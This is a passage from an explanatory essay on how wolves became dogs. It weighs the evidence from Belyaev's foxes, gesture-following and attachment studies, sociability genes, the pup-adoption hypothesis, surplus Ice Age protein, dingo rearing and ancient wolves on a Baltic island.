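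The foxes' Canadian ancestry is no longer in dispute. Rando, Alexander and colleagues, including Trut, examined mitochondrial DNA from 369 foxes in ten farm populations and found only North American lineages, mostly consistent with eastern Canada (*Missing history of a modern domesticate*, 2024).

Belyaev therefore made friendliness common in a population that probably already contained friendly animals, which helps explain why the change took only a few generations. His team also tried to breed river otters caught in the wild, but few reproduced in captivity and the attempt ended. The first people to keep wolves would have faced the same difficulty.

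Lord and colleagues argue that a trait belongs to a domestication syndrome only if it appears or spreads when selection for tameness begins, is more common in the selected population, and is more likely in that population's tamer individuals. They found no species in which the reported traits met all three conditions. The evidence is uneven, as the figures for the foxes show.

| Trait | Selected foxes | Unselected foxes | Recorded earlier on Prince Edward Island |
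|---|---|---|---|
| White patches | 12% | 1% | Yes |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% | No |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% | Yes |
| Ears still floppy after three weeks | 0.23% | 0.17% | Yes |

White patches and curled tails were clearly more common in the selected foxes, but floppy ears were rare in both groups. Foxes also raise their tails when excited, so a curled tail may reflect a fox's mood rather than a change in its anatomy. Because both populations descended from few animals, a gene for white patches could have become common in one of them by chance. Trut's team limited inbreeding, but two small populations can still differ by chance. Repeating the selection in several separate lines would better test whether selection caused the differences.

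Wright and colleagues (2020), in *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, replied that these conditions are too strict and exclude features that nearly all domestic animals share. They defended a small core set of changes in behavior, color, body size and brain size. But they agreed that there is little evidence for pleiotropy, in which a single genetic change affects several traits. This concession is important because Hare's by-product claim depends on some such link between tameness and physical traits.

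In their reply, *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome*, Lord, Larson and Karlsson mainly object that researchers have compared domestic animals with the wrong wild ones. For example, researchers compared domestic horses with Przewalski's horses, which turned out to descend from early domestic horses. Lord and colleagues add that average-sized dogs show no significant reduction in relative brain size compared with modern wolves.

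Other defenders cite a rat experiment. According to *The domestication of the larynx*, selecting wild-caught rats for tameness also changed behavior, physiology and brain chemistry that nobody had selected for. Lord and colleagues note that the rats came from a population living close to people, and that white spotting and tameness were not inherited together. The experiment therefore supports a link between tameness and body chemistry but counts against one between tameness and white fur.

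Skull measurements offer some support for both sides. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*, which used small samples, reports that the skulls of farmed foxes differ more from those of wild foxes than the skulls of selected and unselected farm foxes differ from each other, so much of the change came before Belyaev's experiment. Yet along the main axis of variation, the unselected foxes fell between the wild and selected foxes, which suggests that selection for tameness may have pushed an existing trend further.

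Living dogs have many of the traits of domestication syndrome. More than half of the dogs in some free-living populations have white patches, and *The taming of the neural crest* lists dogs as showing the full syndrome, while most domestic mammals show only part of it. But selection for tameness isn't the only possible cause. White patches might have spread because dogs fed by people no longer needed camouflage to hunt, or because people liked the patches. *Exploring the Domestication Syndrome Hypothesis in Dogs* found that coat pigment did not predict levels of the stress hormone cortisol.

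The timing of changes in the dog's skull also casts doubt on the by-product claim. Trut found shorter, wider snouts in foxes after about 30 generations of selection, but the first dog-shaped skulls come thousands of years after the first dogs. If a shorter snout followed quickly from tameness, it should have appeared sooner in dogs. Either natural selection for tameness was far weaker than Belyaev's selection of foxes, or the skull changed for some other reason, such as a new diet.

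### Following a pointing hand

Hare's claim about social skills rests mostly on a simple test. A person hides food in one of two containers without letting the animal see which, then points or looks at the right one. An animal that ignores the gesture will choose correctly about half the time. In control trials the person gives no gesture, which shows whether the animal can find the food by smell.

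*The Domestication of Social Cognition in Dogs* (Hare et al., 2002) reported that dogs did better than chimpanzees at this kind of task and that wolves raised by humans lacked the dogs' skill, which suggested that dogs had not inherited it unchanged from wolves. Puppies only weeks old succeeded even if they had had little contact with people, so learning from human company seemed an unlikely explanation. The paper concluded that the skill had evolved during domestication.

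That left open whether people had bred dogs to follow human gestures or whether the skill had come with tameness. In 2005 Hare, Trut and others gave the test to Belyaev's foxes, which nobody had selected for their response to gestures. Hare reports that kits from the selected line followed gestures better than control kits of the same age and about as well as dog puppies. He says that control tests showed both groups to be equally motivated, which counts against the possibility that fearful kits failed because they were too nervous to take part. This is the best evidence that skill with gestures can be a by-product of selection for friendliness.

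*Cooperative Communication with Humans Evolved to Emerge Early in Domestic Dogs* (2021), by Hannah Salomons, Hare and colleagues, is the largest comparison of young dogs and wolves, with 44 dog puppies and 37 wolf puppies between 5 and 18 weeks old. The wolves had near-constant human care from a few days after birth, and people fed them by hand and slept beside them. The dogs stayed with their mothers and littermates and saw much less of people. Even so, 17 of the 31 dogs that took the gesture test individually did better than chance, and none of the 26 wolves did. The two groups performed similarly on tests of memory and self-control, so the dogs were not simply better at tests. The dogs were also about 30 times as likely as the wolves to approach a stranger.

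Monique Udell, Nicole Dorey and Clive Wynne had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Wolves Outperform Dogs in Following Human Social Cues* (2008). Their wolves, which people had socialized and handled every day, followed a brief pointing gesture made from a distance without any training. Pet dogs succeeded indoors, but dogs tested outdoors and shelter dogs did not. Udell and her colleagues argued that wolves in earlier studies had failed partly because of the test conditions, and that an animal's surroundings and experience matter more than domestication.

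Hare accepts that wolves can learn to use gestures, but says they need intensive contact with people during a short period early in life, whereas dogs do not. The results are compatible if dogs develop the skill earlier and with far less experience than wolves do. In that case, domestication made an existing ability to follow pointing gestures appear sooner and more reliably, perhaps because puppies that like people pay more attention to them.

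Eye contact may have changed in stages. According to *The Australian dingo*, wolves look at their owners' eyes but do not hold the gaze, while dogs hold it for long periods. Dingoes, which descend from early domestic dogs but have long lived wild in Australia, seek eye contact with people but hold it for less time than dogs. The researchers who tested them concluded that the motivation to make eye contact evolved early in domestication. This is reasonable, but dingoes might instead have lost part of a trait their ancestors had.

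### Were wolves already cooperative?

Friederike Range and Zsófia Virányi, who study wolves and dogs at the Wolf Science Center in Austria, object that most of these experiments measure only how animals treat humans. A dog might do better because it accepts people as partners more readily, not because it is more tolerant or attentive in general. To tell these apart, they raise wolves and dogs in the same way and test them with their own species as well as with people. They reported in *Tracking the Evolutionary Origins of Dog-Human Cooperation* (2015) that the wolves were at least as attentive to their partners as the dogs were. They proposed that dogs inherited their cooperativeness from wolves, which hunt, raise young and defend territory together, and they call this the canine cooperation hypothesis.

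A later experiment at the same center supported it. Sarah Marshall-Pescini, Range, Virányi and colleagues (2017) put food on a tray that two animals could reach only by pulling both ends of a rope at the same time. Pairs of wolves succeeded in 100 of 416 attempts, and pairs of dogs in 2 of 472.

This is strong evidence against the idea that domestication made dogs more cooperative in general. Hare can reply that his claim concerns behavior toward people, and he describes dogs as more attracted to humans than to other dogs. Scavenging may explain the dogs' failure, because an animal that eats scraps alone has little need of a partner. But the result indicates that wolves could already watch a companion and work with it, so selection only had to make them treat humans as companions.

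### Genes linked to sociability

If selection changed how wolves respond to people, it should have left traces in the genome. Bridgett vonHoldt, Udell, Wynne and colleagues looked for them in *Structural Variants in Genes Associated with Human Williams-Beuren Syndrome* (2017). People with Williams-Beuren syndrome lack a short stretch of one chromosome and are often extremely friendly, even to strangers. An earlier scan compared dogs from 85 breeds with 92 grey wolves, according to *The sociability spectrum*, and found one of the strongest differences between them in the matching part of the canine genome.

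VonHoldt's team tested the behavior of 18 dogs and 10 captive wolves that had been socialized to humans. The dogs were much more inclined to seek and prolong contact with humans. The team also found that insertions and deletions in and around two genes, *GTF2I* and *GTF2IRD1*, were associated with how sociable an animal was.

The association could easily be misleading, because the behavioral tests included only 28 animals and dogs and wolves differ in many other ways. Evidence from humans makes the association more credible. *The sociability spectrum* notes that patients whose deletion spares *GTF2I* do not show the extreme friendliness. *Canine hyper-sociability structural variants associated with altered three-dimensional chromatin state* (Tandon, Kubinyi and colleagues, 2024) linked the dog variants to changes in how the DNA folds, which can affect how active nearby genes are. But researchers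 have not settled which gene matters most. *WBSCR Locus*, a 2025 review, emphasizes another gene in the region, *GALNT17*.

Even a secure link between genetic variants and friendliness would not show whether people selected for it. Friendly wolves might have gained more food on their own, or people might have kept friendly pups and killed aggressive ones. Both would favor the same variants. DNA from living animals alone also cannot show whether the variants spread among the first dogs or thousands of years later.

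Evidence from genes and puppies supports an inherited change in social behavior. Hare and Wrangham argue that selection, mostly natural at first, changed the wolf's social responses, so that a dog's affection for people is more than a wolf's attachment to its pack redirected toward humans. The wolf puppies in Salomons's study fit this view, since they had far more human care than the dogs but were still much less willing to approach a stranger. But a pup can be wary of strangers and still be devoted to the person who raised it, and that devotion may have been enough at first for people keeping a wolf in camp.

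## Wolf pups taken and raised by people

In 1865 the English polymath Francis Galton proposed that domestication began with pets. He had collected explorers' reports of people worldwide who caught young wild animals and reared them for pleasure, and he assumed that prehistoric people had done the same. Serpell, who defends a modern version of this idea, lists the traits Galton thought an animal needed to become domestic. It had to be hardy, fond of people, inclined to seek comfort, useful, willing to breed in captivity and easy to tend. Without fondness for people, Galton wrote, it would "fret itself to death, or escape and revert to wildness".

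Galton thought the animal didn't have to be useful at the start, because people enjoyed looking after it. Pets that lacked the right traits would have died of neglect or wandered off, or their owners would have driven them away once they stopped being appealing. The others would have received better treatment and left more young, so Galton was describing unconscious selection.

Humans evolved to help raise one another's children, and Serpell suggests that people raised wolf pups because the same impulse extends to the young of other species. Caring for a wolf pup may be a mistake in evolutionary terms, but it could be less harmful than being too choosy about which infants to help.

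### From the den to the next litter

Recent supporters have proposed more detailed steps for wolves. In *Mothering the Orphaned Pup*, Germonpré, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2021) suggest that male hunters brought pups to camp and nursing women cared for them. *The human-initiated model of wolf domestication*, which Germonpré co-wrote, suggests that hunters may have had reasons other than wanting pets, such as getting rid of competitors for prey or obtaining wolves for rituals. Sociable, playful pups would have bonded with the women and their children. People would probably have killed the warier pups, either at the den or once their temperament became clear, and some of the rest would have lived long enough to breed.

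Mech and Janssens (2021), in *An assessment of current wolf Canis lupus domestication hypotheses*, explain how wolves might have continued to breed near people. The International Wolf Center's *How did wolves become dogs?* describes the steps they propose. People continue to feed the young wolves and keep the cooperative ones. A female that matures in camp mates with a brother or a male from another litter. The pair scent-marks the surrounding area as its territory, and she dens nearby, where people protect her. People then feed and raise her pups, and again keep the cooperative ones. Mech and Janssens think regular feeding is the key, because well-fed wolves stay near people and have less chance to mate with wild ones.

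Supporters disagree about what people did with dangerous adults. Germonpré and colleagues think people tied up or muzzled mature females and killed them after their first litter, whereas Mech and Janssens think people kept only wolves that could live with them peacefully. Driving fierce females away before they gave birth would change the animals faster than restraining them until they had a litter, because it would keep them from passing on their temperament to the next litter in camp.

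The Coppingers objected that a tame wolf's pups are still born wild, so people would have to start again with every litter. This is true of taming alone. But suppose a band raises six pups, two run away, and two are killed for biting people. If the remaining two breed, and fear and aggression are partly inherited, their pups should on average be slightly easier to live with. The change would probably have been much slower than in Belyaev's foxes, because a band with a handful of wolves had little choice about which to breed, and accidents would often have decided which ones survived.

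### Bonding in the first weeks

The age at which people took the pups matters because wolves form their main social bonds during a sensitive period, from roughly one to three weeks of age. In a den, a pup meets only its family during this time. After three weeks, pups quickly come to fear unfamiliar individuals instead of being attracted to them, and by five or six weeks new bonds are increasingly hard to form. Modern handlers therefore usually take pups at eight to ten days, when they are still blind, and bottle-feed them.

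Ice Age people had no bottles or livestock milk, but Serpell cites first-hand accounts of recent hunter-gatherers who breast-fed wolf pups and other young canids. He also suggests that people might have socialized pups without taking them home. In the late eighteenth century, the explorer Samuel Hearne often saw Indigenous people in the far north of North America take wolf pups out of their dens, play with them and carefully put them back, sometimes after painting their faces with red ochre. Serpell thinks that regular handling like this could have been enough to socialize the pups, though Hearne didn't record how they treated people once they grew up.

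Serpell argues that an early bond with people would have made a wolf less dangerous than a scavenger that had only grown used to them. It would also have made the wolf more useful, since guarding, herding and hunting with people all depend on a cooperative relationship. People can tame an adult wolf, but this takes months of isolation and careful handling, and the wolf may still not trust anyone except its handler.

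### Do wolves become attached to people?

The most direct test of this bond is the Strange Situation Test from child psychology, in which a child spends short periods with its caregiver, with a stranger and alone. An attached child seeks contact with the caregiver, especially after a separation, and explores more freely when she is there. In *Human-directed attachment behavior in wolves suggests standing ancestral variation* (2022), Hansen Wheat, Larsson and colleagues gave a version of this test to 10 wolves and 12 Alaskan huskies. Caregivers had raised all the animals the same way from the age of ten days, staying with them around the clock for the first two months. At 23 weeks, each animal went through seven two-minute episodes in which a woman who had helped raise it and a woman it had never met came and went.

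| Behavior | Wolves and dogs together | Difference between them |
|---|---|---|
| Greeting | More toward the caregiver | None found |
| Physical contact | More with the caregiver | None found |
| Exploring the room | More with the caregiver there | None found |
| Following a person who leaves | More often the caregiver | Wolves followed the stranger more than dogs did |
| Standing by the door | More with the stranger there | Wolves did so more |
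| Playing | No preference | Dogs played more |

The wolves also paced, which the dogs hardly did, but they paced much less when the caregiver returned. They crouched only when the stranger was in the room. Hansen Wheat and colleagues concluded that wolves can form attachments to people much like those of dogs, and that this ability therefore did not first evolve during domestication.

Gácsi, Miklósi and Topál (2023), in *Comment on "Human-directed attachment behaviour in wolves"*, reject this conclusion. The animals already knew the room, so being there did not cause the mild stress that the test requires. The caregiver was one of nine people who had shared the work of raising them, so no animal had its own caregiver. The wolves also tried to follow the stranger out while the caregiver was still there, which is odd if her presence made them feel secure. Gácsi and colleagues accept that young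 hand-raised wolves prefer the people who raised them, but argue that this preference is not the same as attachment.

In an earlier study led by Topál, 16-week-old wolves treated their caregiver and a stranger much alike. Ujfalussy, Kurys and colleagues (2017) report in *Differences in greeting behaviour towards humans with varying levels of familiarity* that each of those wolves had grown up at home with its own foster parent. Hansen Wheat and colleagues reply that the wolves had moved to an animal park up to two months before the test, while the dogs in the study still lived with their caregivers.

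The newer study covered only three litters of wolves and two of dogs, so it cannot show how common such bonds are. Still, these wolves preferred the people who raised them and were calmer in their company. The pup-adoption hypothesis requires both, but it doesn't require wolves to meet every criterion for attachment.

The pup-raising explanation also requires some wolves to stay once they are grown, and a 23-week-old wolf is still immature. In *Adult, intensively socialized wolves show features of attachment behaviour to their handler*, Lenkei, Újváry and colleagues (2020) tested adult wolves on a leash. When the handler went out of sight, the wolves pulled and looked toward the hiding place. This suggests that some of the bond lasts into adulthood, but tests of leashed captive wolves can't show whether a free wolf would have stayed in camp.

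### Living with grown wolves

The Coppingers considered the idea of Ice Age people keeping wolves a romantic fantasy, partly because even bottle-fed wolves grow into adults that escape, roam, fear strangers and are hard to train. Serpell replies that these are problems for someone who keeps a wolf in a modern town. In a temporary camp, a wolf could run loose, there was no livestock to kill, and the nearest stranger might be miles away.

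This addresses the inconvenience better than the danger. *The human-initiated model* acknowledges that some socialized adult wolves challenge even familiar people for dominance, and that some may attack a person who appears weak. Such wolves would have been a serious risk in a camp with small children.

Dingoes provide some evidence that upbringing can reduce the danger to children. In *The Role of Socialisation in the Taming and Management of Wild Dingoes*, Brumm and Koungoulos (2022) report that British colonists who raised dingo pups found them uncontrollable and "savage", while Aboriginal families commonly lived with tame dingoes. They suggest that intensive early contact may have suppressed the animals' tendency to see children as prey. The safety record is incomplete, however. An engineer testified that in 1961 a semi-tame dingo had carried off and partly eaten a baby from an Aboriginal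 camp, but his account is probably impossible to verify. Dingoes also weigh only about 16 kilograms, roughly half as much as a small wolf.

### Meat that people could not use

A grown wolf also needs a lot of food. Lahtinen, Clinnick and colleagues (2021), in *Excess protein enabled dog domestication during severe Ice Age winters*, argue that hunters in cold regions could have spared the food. Humans can get only about 20 per cent of their energy from protein, and eating too much lean meat can cause diarrhea and fatal poisoning. In late winter, when plants were scarce and game had lost most of its fat, people would have had more protein than they could safely eat. Wolves can live on lean meat for months, so they could have eaten the surplus.

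To estimate the surplus, Lahtinen and colleagues generously assumed that people could get 45 per cent of their calories from protein, as some Arctic hunter-gatherers do in certain seasons. If they ate nothing but meat, the other 55 per cent had to come from fat. A carcass therefore provides 45 usable calories of protein for every 55 calories of fat, and any protein beyond that is surplus:

surplus energy = 17 × protein − 38 × fat × 45/55

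Suppose a kilogram of dried carcass contains 700 grams of protein and 200 grams of fat. The protein contains 11,900 kilojoules of energy, and people can use about 6,200 of them. That leaves 5,700 kilojoules, or about 1,360 calories, a little over half of the Coppingers' daily figure for a growing wolf. Lahtinen and colleagues found such a surplus in all the main prey of wolves except members of the weasel family.

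The calculation gives the surplus per kilogram, but not how many animals hunters killed or how often they could find fattier food, such as fish or bear. The result makes it plausible that people fed wolves in winter, but does not show that they did.

Surplus meat could equally have fed wild wolves that scavenged what people left behind. Lahtinen and colleagues doubt this, partly because early dogs seem to have eaten different food from humans, which suggests that people fed them selected meat. But some of that evidence comes from a study of supposed Ice Age dogs, and the ones from Goyet and Eliseevichi turned out to be wolves. Serpell has a better argument for adoption. Hunters who kept meat away from scavengers might still have shared it with a wolf they had raised, because they regarded it as a member of the group.

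### Why raising pups was not enough

The anthropologist J. F. Downs objected in 1960 that hunter-gatherers and small-scale farmers in many parts of the world keep wild pets, yet domestication began in only a few places. Galton had already partly answered this by arguing that most species lack the necessary traits. That may explain why people domesticated wolves and not bears, but it does not explain why raising wolves produced dogs so rarely if the practice was common wherever people and wolves lived together.

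Serpell suggests that pet-keeping may itself have been local in the Ice Age, but there is little direct evidence of it anywhere. At Uyun al-Hammam in Jordan, people buried a fox with two humans between 17,000 and 14,000 years ago, and the excavators concluded that it had been a companion. This is only one case, from about the time of the oldest known dogs, so it is weak evidence about earlier pet-keeping. Serpell admits that he relies mainly on recent hunter-gatherers, who may not resemble Ice Age people, but argues that they live in similar ways and that their attitudes to animals are remarkably consistent, even in widely separated regions.

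Aboriginal Australians provide the best-documented case of mobile hunter-gatherers regularly raising the pups of a wild canid. The Pitjantjatjara of central Australia raided dingo dens in midwinter, taking the rising of the Pleiades star cluster as the sign that the season had come. They ate most of the pups but kept some with unusual markings or very pale coats. In various parts of Australia, women breast-fed pups, picked parasites off them and carried them like babies. Families gave them names and a place in the kinship system.

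As the dingo pups grew up, people largely stopped feeding them, and one visitor to a desert camp called an old woman's dingoes "the skinniest dogs I have ever seen". Most seem to have left to breed in the wild when they were 12 to 24 months old. Some communities did not want mature dingoes in camp because they mated with close relatives, which broke human rules. According to the people of Yarralin in northern Australia, their ancestors poisoned dingoes that refused to leave. Any selection this caused would have worked against domestication, because it removed the animals most inclined to stay with people.

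So people can raise wild pups lovingly for many generations without domesticating them. Dingoes descend from early dogs, which should, if anything, have made them easier to domesticate. Serpell argues that people had little reason to keep hungry, thieving adults when they could get new pups every year.

South-eastern Australia may have been an exception. Communities there were larger and more settled and had plenty of fish. They buried tame dingoes, including some well past breeding age and two with fish remains in their stomachs. A few had smaller teeth or shorter, broader snouts than wild dingoes, but most looked like wild ones and probably came from wild dens. This fits the idea that reliable food helps people keep adult animals, though no one knows what caused the unusual skulls and teeth.

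*The human-initiated model* proposes that wolves could have changed even if most of those raised by people left camp. Tame wolves that returned to the wild would have been less afraid of people and so more likely to den near camps and mate with each other. When people raided the nearest dens the next spring, they would often have taken the pups of wolves they had raised. This requires wolves to reuse their dens and people to keep returning to the same places. On Ellesmere Island, wolves used the same two dens in almost every year from 1987 to 2006, and hunters gathered repeatedly in spring at the great mammoth sites of central and eastern Europe.

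The weakness of this proposal is that mating with wild wolves would quickly dilute any change. If a tame wolf mates with a wild one, their pups inherit on average half of the genetic difference between the parents, and if those pups also mate with wild wolves, the next generation inherits a quarter. The proposal therefore explains how domestication might have begun slowly, but not why there was a strong barrier between dogs and wolves by the end of the Ice Age. Its supporters suggest that as human populations grew, people exchanged pups more often, raided fewer dens, and may later have killed hybrid pups.

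Greger Larson and Dorian Fuller suggest instead that a population of Ice Age wolves might have become genetically distinct from other wolves by following human hunters, without people raising any pups. Similarly, some North American wolves that follow migrating caribou have become genetically distinct from wolves that stay in the forest. The International Wolf Center also describes this explanation.

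### Two wolves on an island

Better evidence for pup adoption would be wolves that people clearly kept into adulthood. A possible case comes from Stora Karlsö, a Swedish island of 2.5 square kilometres in the Baltic Sea, about 80 kilometres from the mainland. The island has no native land mammals, and seal hunters and fishers used a cave there for thousands of years. *Gray wolves in an anthropogenic context on a small island* (Girdland-Flink, Bergström and colleagues, 2025) reports DNA from two canids found in the cave and identifies both as wolves, with no significant sign of dog ancestry. One was a juvenile from about 4,700 years ago, and the other was an adult female from about 3,200 years ago.

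Both had eaten a lot of food from the sea, and fish seems to have made up a large share of the juvenile's diet. The female was small and had lower genetic diversity than any of the 72 other ancient wolves in the comparison, as an animal from a small captive population might. Long-standing damage near the elbow of one front leg probably made it harder for her to move. The Francis Crick Institute's *Ancient wolves on remote Baltic Sea island reveal link to prehistoric humans* raised the possibility that people had cared for her.

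Janssens and Mech are leading supporters of pup adoption, yet they argue that these wolves more likely reached the island by themselves. They point out that wolves have reached Wrangel Island in the Arctic, about 140 kilometres from the mainland. In *Reply to Janssens and Mech*, Girdland-Flink, Bergström and colleagues (2026) still think people brought the wolves, because the southern Baltic rarely freezes long enough for wolves to cross. They concede that the wolves could have arrived naturally, and add that they never claimed anyone had cared for the injured female.

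The juvenile's diet is the most persuasive evidence, since the island has no shallow rivers or estuaries where a wolf could easily catch fish. The low genetic diversity is weaker evidence, because small wild populations can lose diversity too. About 1,500 years separate the two animals, so they do not show that people bred wolves there continuously. Both also lived more than 10,000 years after the oldest known dogs, and people on the island had dogs about 4,000 years ago. The find therefore suggests at most that people could keep wolves, without suggesting that this was how wolves had become dogs.

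Wild-born wolf pups can already bond with people, so if dogs began as adopted pups, people did not have to create that ability. But most pups that people took early enough would have formed some kind of bond, so the ability alone would not have separated the ancestors of dogs from other wolves. Most of the selection would have come later, when the animals were grown and people decided which ones to feed, drive away or kill.
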